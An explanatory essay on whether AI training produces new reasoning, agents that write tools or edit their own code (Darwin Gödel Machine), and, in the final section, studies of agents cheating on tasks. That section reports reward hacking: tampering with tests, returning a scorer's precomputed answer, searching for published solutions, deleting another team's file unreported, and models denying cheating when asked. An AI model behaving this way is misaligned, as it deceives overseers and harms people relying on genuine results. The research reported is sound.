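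Xie's survey offers some evidence on this point. Xie examined 38 of the 372 groups of results in the October release, using an AI reading of each to identify the main devices in the proofs and compare them with earlier work. Many of the devices appeared to be new, including the use of polynomial multiplication to bound ω, although part of that argument resembles earlier work that OpenAI's paper did not cite. Others applied an established theorem in an unfamiliar field, such as a proof about an infinite group that relied on a 1983 theorem about maps with no approximate fixed points. Xie found no new theory on the scale of the frameworks that have reorganized whole areas of mathematics, but very few mathematicians have ever produced one, and OpenAI had asked for solutions, not theories. Xie's judgements are provisional.

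Mathematicians also do much of their work by using old methods in new places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recalls the saying that every mathematician has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. He found one of his own tricks in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems he thought could hardly be further apart, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

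Whether other people can use the ideas for something else, as professional Go players did after AlphaGo, is a better test than surprise. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 results could do many new things with them. For one of those results, OpenAI's model devised a lemma to show that certain circuits with three layers of logic gates must be very large, and Xie has already used it to prove a similar bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers from three upwards.

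## Language models trained by trial and error: new reasoning or reweighted reasoning

A language model's action set consists of pieces of text called tokens. At each step, the model gives every token a probability, and the software running it draws one. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the usual formula for these probabilities never gives exactly zero. Every finite text therefore has some chance of appearing, and training can only change which texts the model has a realistic chance of producing.

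A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero or, in practice, above some small threshold. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model has an even chance of getting each one right. It will write the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the chance for each step to 90%, it will succeed about 12% of the time. Each step was already likely before training, but the whole solution was too unlikely to appear in practice. Researchers could reasonably call this change either reweighting or new reasoning.

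### How RLVR changes a model

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers often train it further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and the checker gives each solution *i* a reward *rᵢ* of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. The training program then calculates an "advantage" for each solution:

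*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two solutions out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The program adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so training also makes any mistaken or pointless steps in a correct solution more likely.

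If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) explains. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving it in eight attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore provide no training signal.

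An update can directly strengthen only what the model has sampled. But the same weights produce all of the model's texts, so strengthening a step in one solution can make that step more likely in solutions to other problems. Much of the disagreement about RLVR is over how far this indirect effect reaches.

### Pass@k

Researchers usually use pass@k to measure the range of problems a model can solve. It is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

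In practice, nobody knows *p*. Researchers draw *n* attempts, count the number *c* that are correct, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. With ten attempts, two of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of these contain only wrong answers. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Researchers then average the result over all the problems in a test.

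A score of zero on a single problem is weak evidence that a model can't solve it, because a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts will fail 1,024 times in a row about 36% of the time.

### Base models overtake trained models at large k

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a LLaMA-3.1 model with 8 billion on six problem sets, ranging from school arithmetic to AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. They also tested programming and problems with images, using models that had already learned to follow instructions before RLVR.

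The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models, which hadn't been trained by trial and error, overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of problems called Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

Longer training widened the gap. Over 450 training steps, a 7-billion-weight model's pass@1 on its training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, but its pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On similar problems kept out of training, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

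The trained models also solved few problems that the base models could not. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On a selection of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model missed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model, which got 29 school arithmetic problems wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29.

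Yue and colleagues found a different pattern with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions clearly beat its base model at both small and large *k*. This shows that the small model was capable of more reasoning than RLVR had brought out of it. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned partly by reinforcement learning, so it is still unclear where its reasoning came from.

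Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR stays close to the base model because there are far more possible texts than Go games (roughly 10^10,000 versus 10^768, by the estimates in their conference talk). A language model that started from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did, would almost never write a correct solution, so it would almost never earn a reward. Starting from a base model solves this problem, but nearly all the attempts then resemble what the base model already writes.

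In the same talk, they asked whether language models had yet had an "AlphaGo moment" like move 37. But move 37 would not count as new by the standard of pass@k, because a model of human play that gave it a 1 in 10,000 chance would find it within 10,000 attempts about 63% of the time. The designers also never wrote down which solutions the base model could reach, so a solution can be within its reach and still be unlisted.

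### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compare the base and trained models question by question. They define a model's *empirical support* as the set of questions for which it produces at least one verified correct answer within a given number of attempts. Each question falls into one of four groups: both models solve it, only the trained model does (a gain), only the base model does (a loss), or neither does.

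Their main test case was ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. ProRL's developers had argued that earlier experiments stopped too soon and covered only one subject, such as mathematics. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer, using several techniques to stop it from settling too early on a narrow range of answers. They reported that it could solve problems that its base model could not, even with extensive sampling. Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*.

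The second version of ProRL gained 48 of 3,404 questions and lost 175, with most questions getting between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that rarely solves a question may succeed in one round of sampling and fail in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Every other model tested also lost more questions in total than it gained, though the difference was smaller for two models with 14 billion weights, which gained 8 and 16 questions and lost 23 each.

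ProRL's gains were real on some tasks. It still led the base model at the largest number of attempts on three kinds of puzzle, and 39 of the 48 new questions were outside mathematics. On other tasks, it mostly became more reliable. On one hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, it solved 96% on the first attempt and the base model solved 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but at 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. ProRL would still be the better choice for someone limited to a few attempts.

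Further training does not always reduce coverage. Using the same base model and dataset, Wu and colleagues also compared RLVR with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. Supervised training maintained or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while RLVR reduced it on four.

### Composing learned skills

A base model may know two skills but almost never use them together. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine them. They used invented functions that transform strings of letters, so the model could not have seen the problems before. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles every letter, then *g*(*f*(abc)) is ccbbaa.

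Yuan and colleagues first taught a model individual functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to combine new pairs, and also more than two functions at once, which it had never practised. Training it to predict the next token on the same data did not teach it to do this. Yuan and colleagues report in a blog post that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them either.

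Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, designed an experiment in which they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c", and another "bc" to "a". They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required reducing a long string to a single letter. The reward depended only on the final letter and on whether the solution was in the right format.

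The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. It had to find shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which combines the two rules above. Its earlier training data contained no such shortcuts. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts.

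At first, the model mostly applied one rule per step. Valid shortcuts became common after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps. By the end, most shortcuts it used were ones it had used before. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare them to the macro-actions of Sutton, Precup and Singh. The model formed its shortcuts itself, whereas Sutton and colleagues supplied their macro-actions by hand.

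This result is consistent with the rule that an update directly strengthens only what the model has sampled. In the training set, 60% of the problems were short enough to solve one rule at a time, so the model could earn rewards from the start. It probably came across shortcuts by chance while working on problems it could already solve, and training then made them common enough to use on harder ones. Reinforcement learning did not reliably produce shortcuts when the base model had practised the same rules in earlier training but had rarely applied several of them in a row.

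Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, this time simplifying logic circuits. They tested it on four groups of 40 circuits that were too long to simplify one step at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in the respective groups within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required, on seven of the nine circuits used to test for this.

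Other researchers have found that models combine skills less readily. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models usually failed on problems that needed two mathematical skills, even when they had mastered each skill separately. Their accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. The model in *Select and Improve* (2026) knew the individual skills, but reinforcement learning helped it solve chains of three to five problems only if it had first seen worked examples of two-part chains.

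*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined problems helps more than practice on separate skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems instead of the original single ones raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

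It is less clear whether a model must already have some experience combining skills. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that the model used by Yuan and colleagues had already learned from a large body of text, which may have taught it something about combining operations. If so, reinforcement learning may have strengthened an existing ability to combine skills instead of creating one, though the particular combinations could still be new.

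### Mazes that the base model never solved

Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* that RLVR can produce solutions its base model could not find by sampling. Their paper appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, pictures of mazes and asked it to list the moves (up, down, left or right). An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the known path.

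Before RLVR, the model solved 17% of four-move mazes within 1,024 attempts, but no five-move mazes at any number of attempts. After training on 4,700 mazes with paths of up to five moves, it solved five-move mazes 7.6% of the time on the first attempt and all of them within 128 attempts. Shen and colleagues conclude that the original model effectively never produced correct paths for these mazes and that RLVR had produced new behaviour.

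However, a zero means less here than it would in mathematics, because there are only 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sequences of five moves. A program that chose moves at random would solve about 63% of these mazes within 1,024 attempts, so the original model did much worse than chance. The training still clearly taught it something, because a random sequence would be right on the first attempt only about 0.1% of the time.

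The trained model also solved some mazes longer than any in its training. Within 1,024 attempts, it solved 41% of six-move mazes and 14% of seven-move mazes, compared with about 22% and 6% for a program that made the right number of random moves. It solved no mazes of eight or more moves.

Shen and colleagues also gave the model more information than a simple check of the final answer would, by giving partial credit for the number of correct moves before the first mistake. If the correct path was "up, up, right, right, down", an answer that began "up, up, left" earned more than one that began "left". The model could therefore learn the start of a path before it had ever found a whole one. They also chose more of the shortest and longest training mazes, so that the model kept practising both mazes it could already solve and mazes it couldn't. Their result shows that RLVR can raise a model's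 score above zero with this kind of help, but not that a reward for complete solutions alone would have been enough.

The training also raised accuracy on long questions about real transit maps from 6.0% to 7.5%, while supervised training on the same mazes lowered it to 4.1%.

### Lucky guesses and thresholds

Pass@k usually checks only the final answer, so it can count lucky guesses as solutions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

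Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky guesses explain why base models catch up. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a solution only if its answer is correct and its reasoning passes a check by another language model. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight model trained by RLVR beat its base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

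This result depends on how well the judging model detects bad reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, leaving the final answer correct. The judge used by Wen and colleagues accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones, so its acceptance of a solution is poor evidence that the reasoning was sound.

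Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand. On the hardest school arithmetic problems each model could solve, the base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same crossover in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores in mathematics, but it does not explain the whole pattern.

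The result also depends on how often a model must solve a problem to count as able to solve it. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts and a trained model solves it in half of its attempts. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the solution was already in the base model's support, but with a threshold of 1 in 100, training added it. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts, for several such fractions. It also shows that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares that gives more weight to the low fractions, where lucky hits count most.

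The best threshold depends on how people want to use the model. If a computer can check every answer quickly, as it can with a proof written in Lean, one success in 1,000 attempts may be enough. If a person has to read every answer, a solution that appears this rarely is almost useless.

### The choice of tasks and the strongest models

Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up only on tasks they already do well. Yue and colleagues' 7-billion-weight base model could solve 96.2% of one popular set of math problems within 256 attempts, so training could add at most 3.8 percentage points. Abdulsalam and colleagues made their hardest problems too long for the base model's usual method, which left much more room for improvement. Neither kind of test measures how often RLVR produces new solutions on the tasks people give to models.

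Limits on solution length can also make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that runs out of space scores zero even if it was about to reach the answer. Taşaltı and colleagues found that letting models write longer solutions could change pass@64 by more than 50 percentage points.

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights. In their talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a 2025 model they described as close to the best available at reasoning. This is some evidence that their result is not limited to small models, but developers have kept changing their training methods since then. Companies also generally do not release the base models behind their strongest systems, so outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison on them.

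The mathematical results of 2026 show that the strongest models can write new proofs, but they don't show how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning. Sampling the base models might not settle this. A base model would probably fail to produce a 111-page proof in any practical number of attempts, but that could mean either that it lacked the ideas or that it couldn't connect hundreds of steps without a mistake.

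## Agents that write their own tools

A language model that solves competition problems only has to write an answer, but an agent also takes actions. Software runs the model in a loop, carries out each action the model writes, and returns the result as input for the next step. The designers decide what counts as an action, so the same model can have a short list of possible actions or a very long one.

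### Choosing from a menu or writing code

In one common design, people write a set of tools, such as a price lookup and a currency converter, and the model picks a tool by name and fills in its inputs. In another design, the model acts by writing a program, which the software runs. The program can call the same tools repeatedly, store their results and use those results to choose what to do next.

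Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest of 20 phones priced in different currencies. An agent that picks from a menu of tools makes 20 calls to look up the prices and 20 to convert them, then compares the results, while an agent that writes code can write one program that goes through all 20 phones and prints the cheapest.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared these designs on 82 tasks that typically required several tools. The strongest of the 17 models tested, a version of GPT-4, solved 74% of the tasks when it wrote code and 54% when it named tools in plain text. It also needed fewer turns with code, 5.5 on average instead of 7.7. Weaker models generally gained less from code, and the best open model did slightly better with a menu, so the larger action set helps most when the model can program well.

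### Voyager's library of programs

An agent can save the code it writes. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent that did this in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make better and better tools. Voyager used GPT-4 without changing its weights, and its only standing goal was to discover as many different things as possible.

Voyager repeated the same loop for each new task:

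1. GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the agent's belongings, surroundings and past successes, such as making a stone shovel.
2. GPT-4 wrote a program for the task. It could use basic control functions that people had supplied, along with up to five stored programs whose descriptions resembled the task.
3. Voyager ran the program and sent the game's messages and any program errors back to GPT-4, which revised the program. In one case, a message showed that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks, so GPT-4 added a step to get them.
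4. A separate copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task had succeeded and, if not, suggested a correction. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.
5. If the program worked, Voyager stored it with a description, and later programs could call it.

Each stored program works much like a macro-action, except that the model wrote it.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. Without the library, its discoveries tended to level off. Both versions made wooden, stone and iron tools in each of their three runs, but only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one of its runs.

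Wang and colleagues then put the agent in a new world with no belongings and gave it four new tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. With its library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and averaged 18 to 21 rounds, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and averaged 26 to 36 rounds. The runs were few, but they suggest that the library mainly made tasks quicker and that most were possible without it.

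The library never extended the underlying control functions. GPT-4 sometimes wrote programs that failed because they called functions that did not exist. It also proposed making a copper sword, which the game did not contain.

### Other models that make tools

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), a strong, expensive model wrote a reusable Python function for a type of problem, and a cheaper model used it on later problems of that type. The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) describes related systems, including CREATOR and CRAFT. CREATOR wrote tools for individual problems, which led to repetition, and CRAFT tried to make the tools less repetitive.

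Some later agents make tools during a task. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with an agent that could only type commands into a shell, the standard text interface to a computer. After each step, the software prompted the model to consider whether a new tool would help. One tool it wrote replaced text in a file and warned if the text was missing. The standard command for this reports success even when it changes nothing, so an agent can wrongly conclude that it has fixed a fault.

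On 500 real software problems, making tools raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate from 70.6% to 75.4% and its average cost per problem from $0.56 to $0.68. With GPT-5, the success rate rose from 65.0% to 68.4% at about the same cost. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could combine shell commands to get the same result as a custom search tool, but it would often need several steps.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

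An agent's own program is also code, so an agent that can edit files can edit itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests.

The experiment began with one agent, which was built around a fixed language model and had a shell and a simple file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analysed the records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. If the new agent ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Keeping weaker agents was useful because the best agent's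 line of descent included two drops in performance.

The share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The original agent's editor could only show or replace whole files. Later agents could show selected lines and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a problem and used a model to choose the best. The designers had not listed these features, but an experienced programmer could have predicted many of them.

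Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in the new agents did not help produce later ones. Performance rose at first but soon slowed. In the second, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so a bad change held back everything after it. The full system outperformed both controls on both sets of problems.

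The improvements also worked with another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original agent solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench problems with it, and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed, as did the model's weights and the limits of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agents ran.

### What the successors added

Later systems changed how the search evaluates parents and uses its archive. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a parent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Group-Evolving Agents combine different branches of the archive.

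Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, gave the editing agent more evidence to compare, either its own attempts at different problems or another branch's attempt at the same problem. Starting from 50.8% on 60 Polyglot problems, their system reached 93.2% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 77.9%, with the same number of test runs and edits. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the scores were 78.3% and 73.3%, a difference of only three problems, which is much weaker evidence.

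The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure, written by people, to turn test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite this procedure too. In runs where the tasks were reviewing papers and designing rewards for simulated robots, the agents added records of past performance and a memory of what they had tried. The researchers then used the evolved procedure on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, it raised the median score from 0 to 0.62, while the original procedure left it at 0. The starting agent had scored 0 because it did not use the required answer format, so some of the gain came from learning that format.

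In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, people still fixed how the system chose parents and scored agents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents, so the scoring can change too. The objective stays the same within each stage of the search but can change between stages.

### Building a routine from three actions

Suppose an agent has three actions: read a file, write a file and run a program. It can take at most 15 steps. It has to find the metropolitan area that accounts for the largest share of its state's fraud reports. The number of reports in each area is listed in 52 files, one for each state or territory, and the tables start on different lines in different files.

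The agent reads two files to learn the layout, writes a program that finds each table and calculates the shares, and runs it. One file has an unusual heading that causes an error, so the agent reads that file, corrects the program, runs it again and writes the answer. This takes eight steps, whereas reading every file would take 52. The software saves the program as `area_shares` and lists it in the agent's instructions from then on. If the next question asks for the area with the smallest share, the agent can run `area_shares` and write the answer in only two steps.

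The agent's action set now includes a program that no designer put there. The program also makes a correct answer easier to find. If each step had a 90% chance of going as described, all eight steps for the first question would do so 43% of the time, but the two steps for the next question would do so 81% of the time. With a budget of 15 steps, the agent can answer four questions if it keeps the program, but only one if it rebuilds the program for every question.

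Adding `area_shares` does not change the interface or its permissions. The agent still reads, writes and runs files, and `area_shares` is one of the files it can run. If the software blocks internet access, a program that tries to download newer reports will still fail. In a Markov decision process whose actions are these three primitives, the action set A(*s*) is the same, but the state has changed because it includes the files on the computer. The agent could always have written the command to run `area_shares`, but the command would have produced an error before the file existed.

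### Tools under a fixed budget

The fraud question comes from *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which measures how much such routines help. The agents answered questions about large collections of files with a shell and a file editor. Other agents built tools for them in advance, such as a searchable catalogue of the files. The system kept a new tool only if an agent repeating a question used it, did not take many more steps, and did not switch to an answer with weaker evidence.

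On questions about 4,180 tables, the tools raised Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 36% to 58% with a budget of 15 steps. With 30 steps, accuracy was 60% without tools and 68% with tools that the system had developed under a 20-step budget. The smaller gain with more steps suggests that the tools helped largely by saving steps.

The tools also prevented some mistakes. On a question about the 2018 violent crime rate in Albany County, the agent with the tools found the right table and finished within four steps in all three runs. Without them, it took nine or ten steps and chose the wrong table in two of the three runs.

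Adding tools can also make an agent worse. Yang and colleagues tested another method that kept every tool that ran without an error. One of these tools searched the files line by line, and 121 of the 126 calls to it timed out. Accuracy with this method was 26%, ten points lower than with no added tools. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that even leading models had difficulty writing precise tools in a single attempt.

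### Has the agent enlarged its action set?

Yang and colleagues define a tool as a "named, callable program added to the agent's action space". By this definition, the agent that wrote `area_shares` has enlarged its action set. This fits how the agent works, because the model can now choose the routine by name instead of working it out again.

A critic could reply that the agent has added nothing. Python is a universal programming language, so with enough time and memory, a Python program can carry out any procedure that any computer can. An agent that can write and run any Python program can therefore express every possible routine from the start. `area_shares` was one of those programs before the agent wrote it, just as move 37 was a legal move before it was played.

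The critic is right about what the agent could express, but this tells us almost nothing about what it will do. *Darwin Gödel Machine* claims, more hopefully, that Python gives the system the potential to build any computable machine. But the first agent in the archive could already run Python, so it had the same potential as the best one, yet it solved 20% of the problems while the best solved 50%. A program that typed random characters and ran them would have this potential too. Since all three have it, it can't explain why one agent builds a useful tool and another does not, or predict how long either will take.

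A complete list of possible programs would not show what each one does. Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Someone who knows that an agent can run any program still has to find out which programs it will write and what happens when they run.

Jiang and colleagues mention a similar approach in reinforcement learning. In principle, one could combine all possible environments into a single "universal MDP" whose state records which environment the agent is in. Finding a new environment would then count as exploring that MDP. They keep the environments separate because that makes the problem's modular structure easier to use.

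A library of self-written tools can add to what an agent can do within a fixed budget, though not to what it could do with unlimited time. Suppose an agent can write 1,000 tokens per step and has ten steps for each question, so it can write at most 10,000 tokens of new code per question. Over many questions, it could build a library of 100,000 tokens and use all of it with a single call. An agent without the library could not get the same result within ten steps unless a program of 10,000 tokens or fewer could do the same job.

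Universality also concerns what a program can calculate, not what it can access. No program can read a file that the computer's permissions effectively block, or pick up a radio signal without hardware that responds to one. Layzell's evolved radio gained a new way of sensing, whereas these agents found new ways to use the access they already had. The more access an agent has, the more its programs can do, including things its designers would not want.

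## Agents that cheat on tasks: actions that were possible but not intended

An agent that can use a shell can run any command its permissions allow, and its designers will have thought about only a few of them. For any deployed agent, we can distinguish the behaviours its interface permits, those its designers foresaw, and those they wanted. An interface permits a behaviour if the behaviour is technically possible, even if the agent's instructions forbid it. For example, if an agent has web access but is told not to use it, its interface still permits it to search the web.

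The actions a system permits, the ones its designers foresee and the ones they want overlap in different ways. AlphaGo's interface permitted move 37, and its designers wanted strong moves, but nobody foresaw this one. Layzell's equipment permitted the evolved radio, which he neither foresaw nor wanted. Designers can also foresee behaviour they don't want. A company that lets an agent issue refunds knows that it may refund the wrong customer, but accepts the risk because the agent would otherwise be of little use.

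Specification gaming is behaviour that the interface permits and that scores well, but that the designers do not want. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, defines the closely related term "reward hacking" as optimizing a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. An agent that rewrites the tests so that a broken program passes has gamed the specification, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong file while trying to repair the program, and then fails the tests, has made a mistake. Rewriting the tests is gaming even if the designers foresaw it, and any experienced programmer knows that an agent with access to the tests could change them.

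### How often agents cheat

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a measure of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model worked through 25 scenarios, and its score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios used 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating meant tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, or crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected.

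In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The interface permitted the deletion, which did free up space. Gray Swan's testers had foreseen this kind of behaviour, but a company using such an agent might not have. In a real company, the other team might have learned of the deletion only when its work failed, the kind of late discovery Wiener warned about.

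OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four models with openly available weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Much of this difference must come from the models themselves, because they all faced the same scenarios.

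Small differences between models mean little because the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Even the lowest rate, 0.8% per run, matters for an agent that works all day, because it gives about a 55% chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs. An agent's rate in everyday use could be higher or lower, depending on how often its tasks offer a tempting shortcut.

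An earlier study found that the rate of cheating varied widely between sets of tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, examined runs by OpenAI's o3 on two sets: HCAST, which is mostly software problems, and RE-Bench, which is research problems in machine learning. METR found cheating in 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST (0.7%) and 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench (30.4%). One likely reason for the difference is that agents could see how RE-Bench would score them. On one task, o3 had to write a faster program for a calculation. Instead, its program found and returned the correct answer that the scorer had already computed.

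METR also asked o3 ten times whether its approach matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. This suggests that o3 could recognize unwanted behaviour, so it probably didn't cheat because it misunderstood the task. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

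Researchers therefore have to inspect what agents did. METR (2025) later released MALT, a collection of agent runs that people had reviewed and labelled. It includes runs in which models cheated unprompted, runs in which researchers had asked them to cheat, and ordinary runs for comparison. METR had begun using language models to look for cheating and needed labelled runs to test how reliably they found it.

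### Telling agents not to cheat

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Each model attempted each task under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs, all of them audited. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. For example, some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others looked for answers in the systems that ran the test.

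The second prompt told the models to solve each task legitimately and not to search for the solution online. The third also listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no instruction to 8.5% with the strictest prompt. Even then, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when instructed not to, though with only 23 tasks per prompt, some of these increases may be due to chance.

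The remaining cheating also involved less web searching and more probing of the test's own systems. Perhaps the models looked for another shortcut when the prompt ruled out the first. Or the instructions may have reduced web searching more than other kinds of cheating, leaving those kinds as a larger share of the total. Counting how many runs contained each kind of cheating under each prompt would help distinguish between these explanations.

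An instruction can make a behaviour rarer, but the interface still permits it. Removing web access would have prevented web searches under any prompt, but many useful tasks require the web. Developers can also change what they reward. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that they must design training tasks carefully to prevent models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. If a shortcut earns no extra reward, training doesn't reinforce it, though the model can still take it.

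### Did the agent invent the shortcut or copy it?

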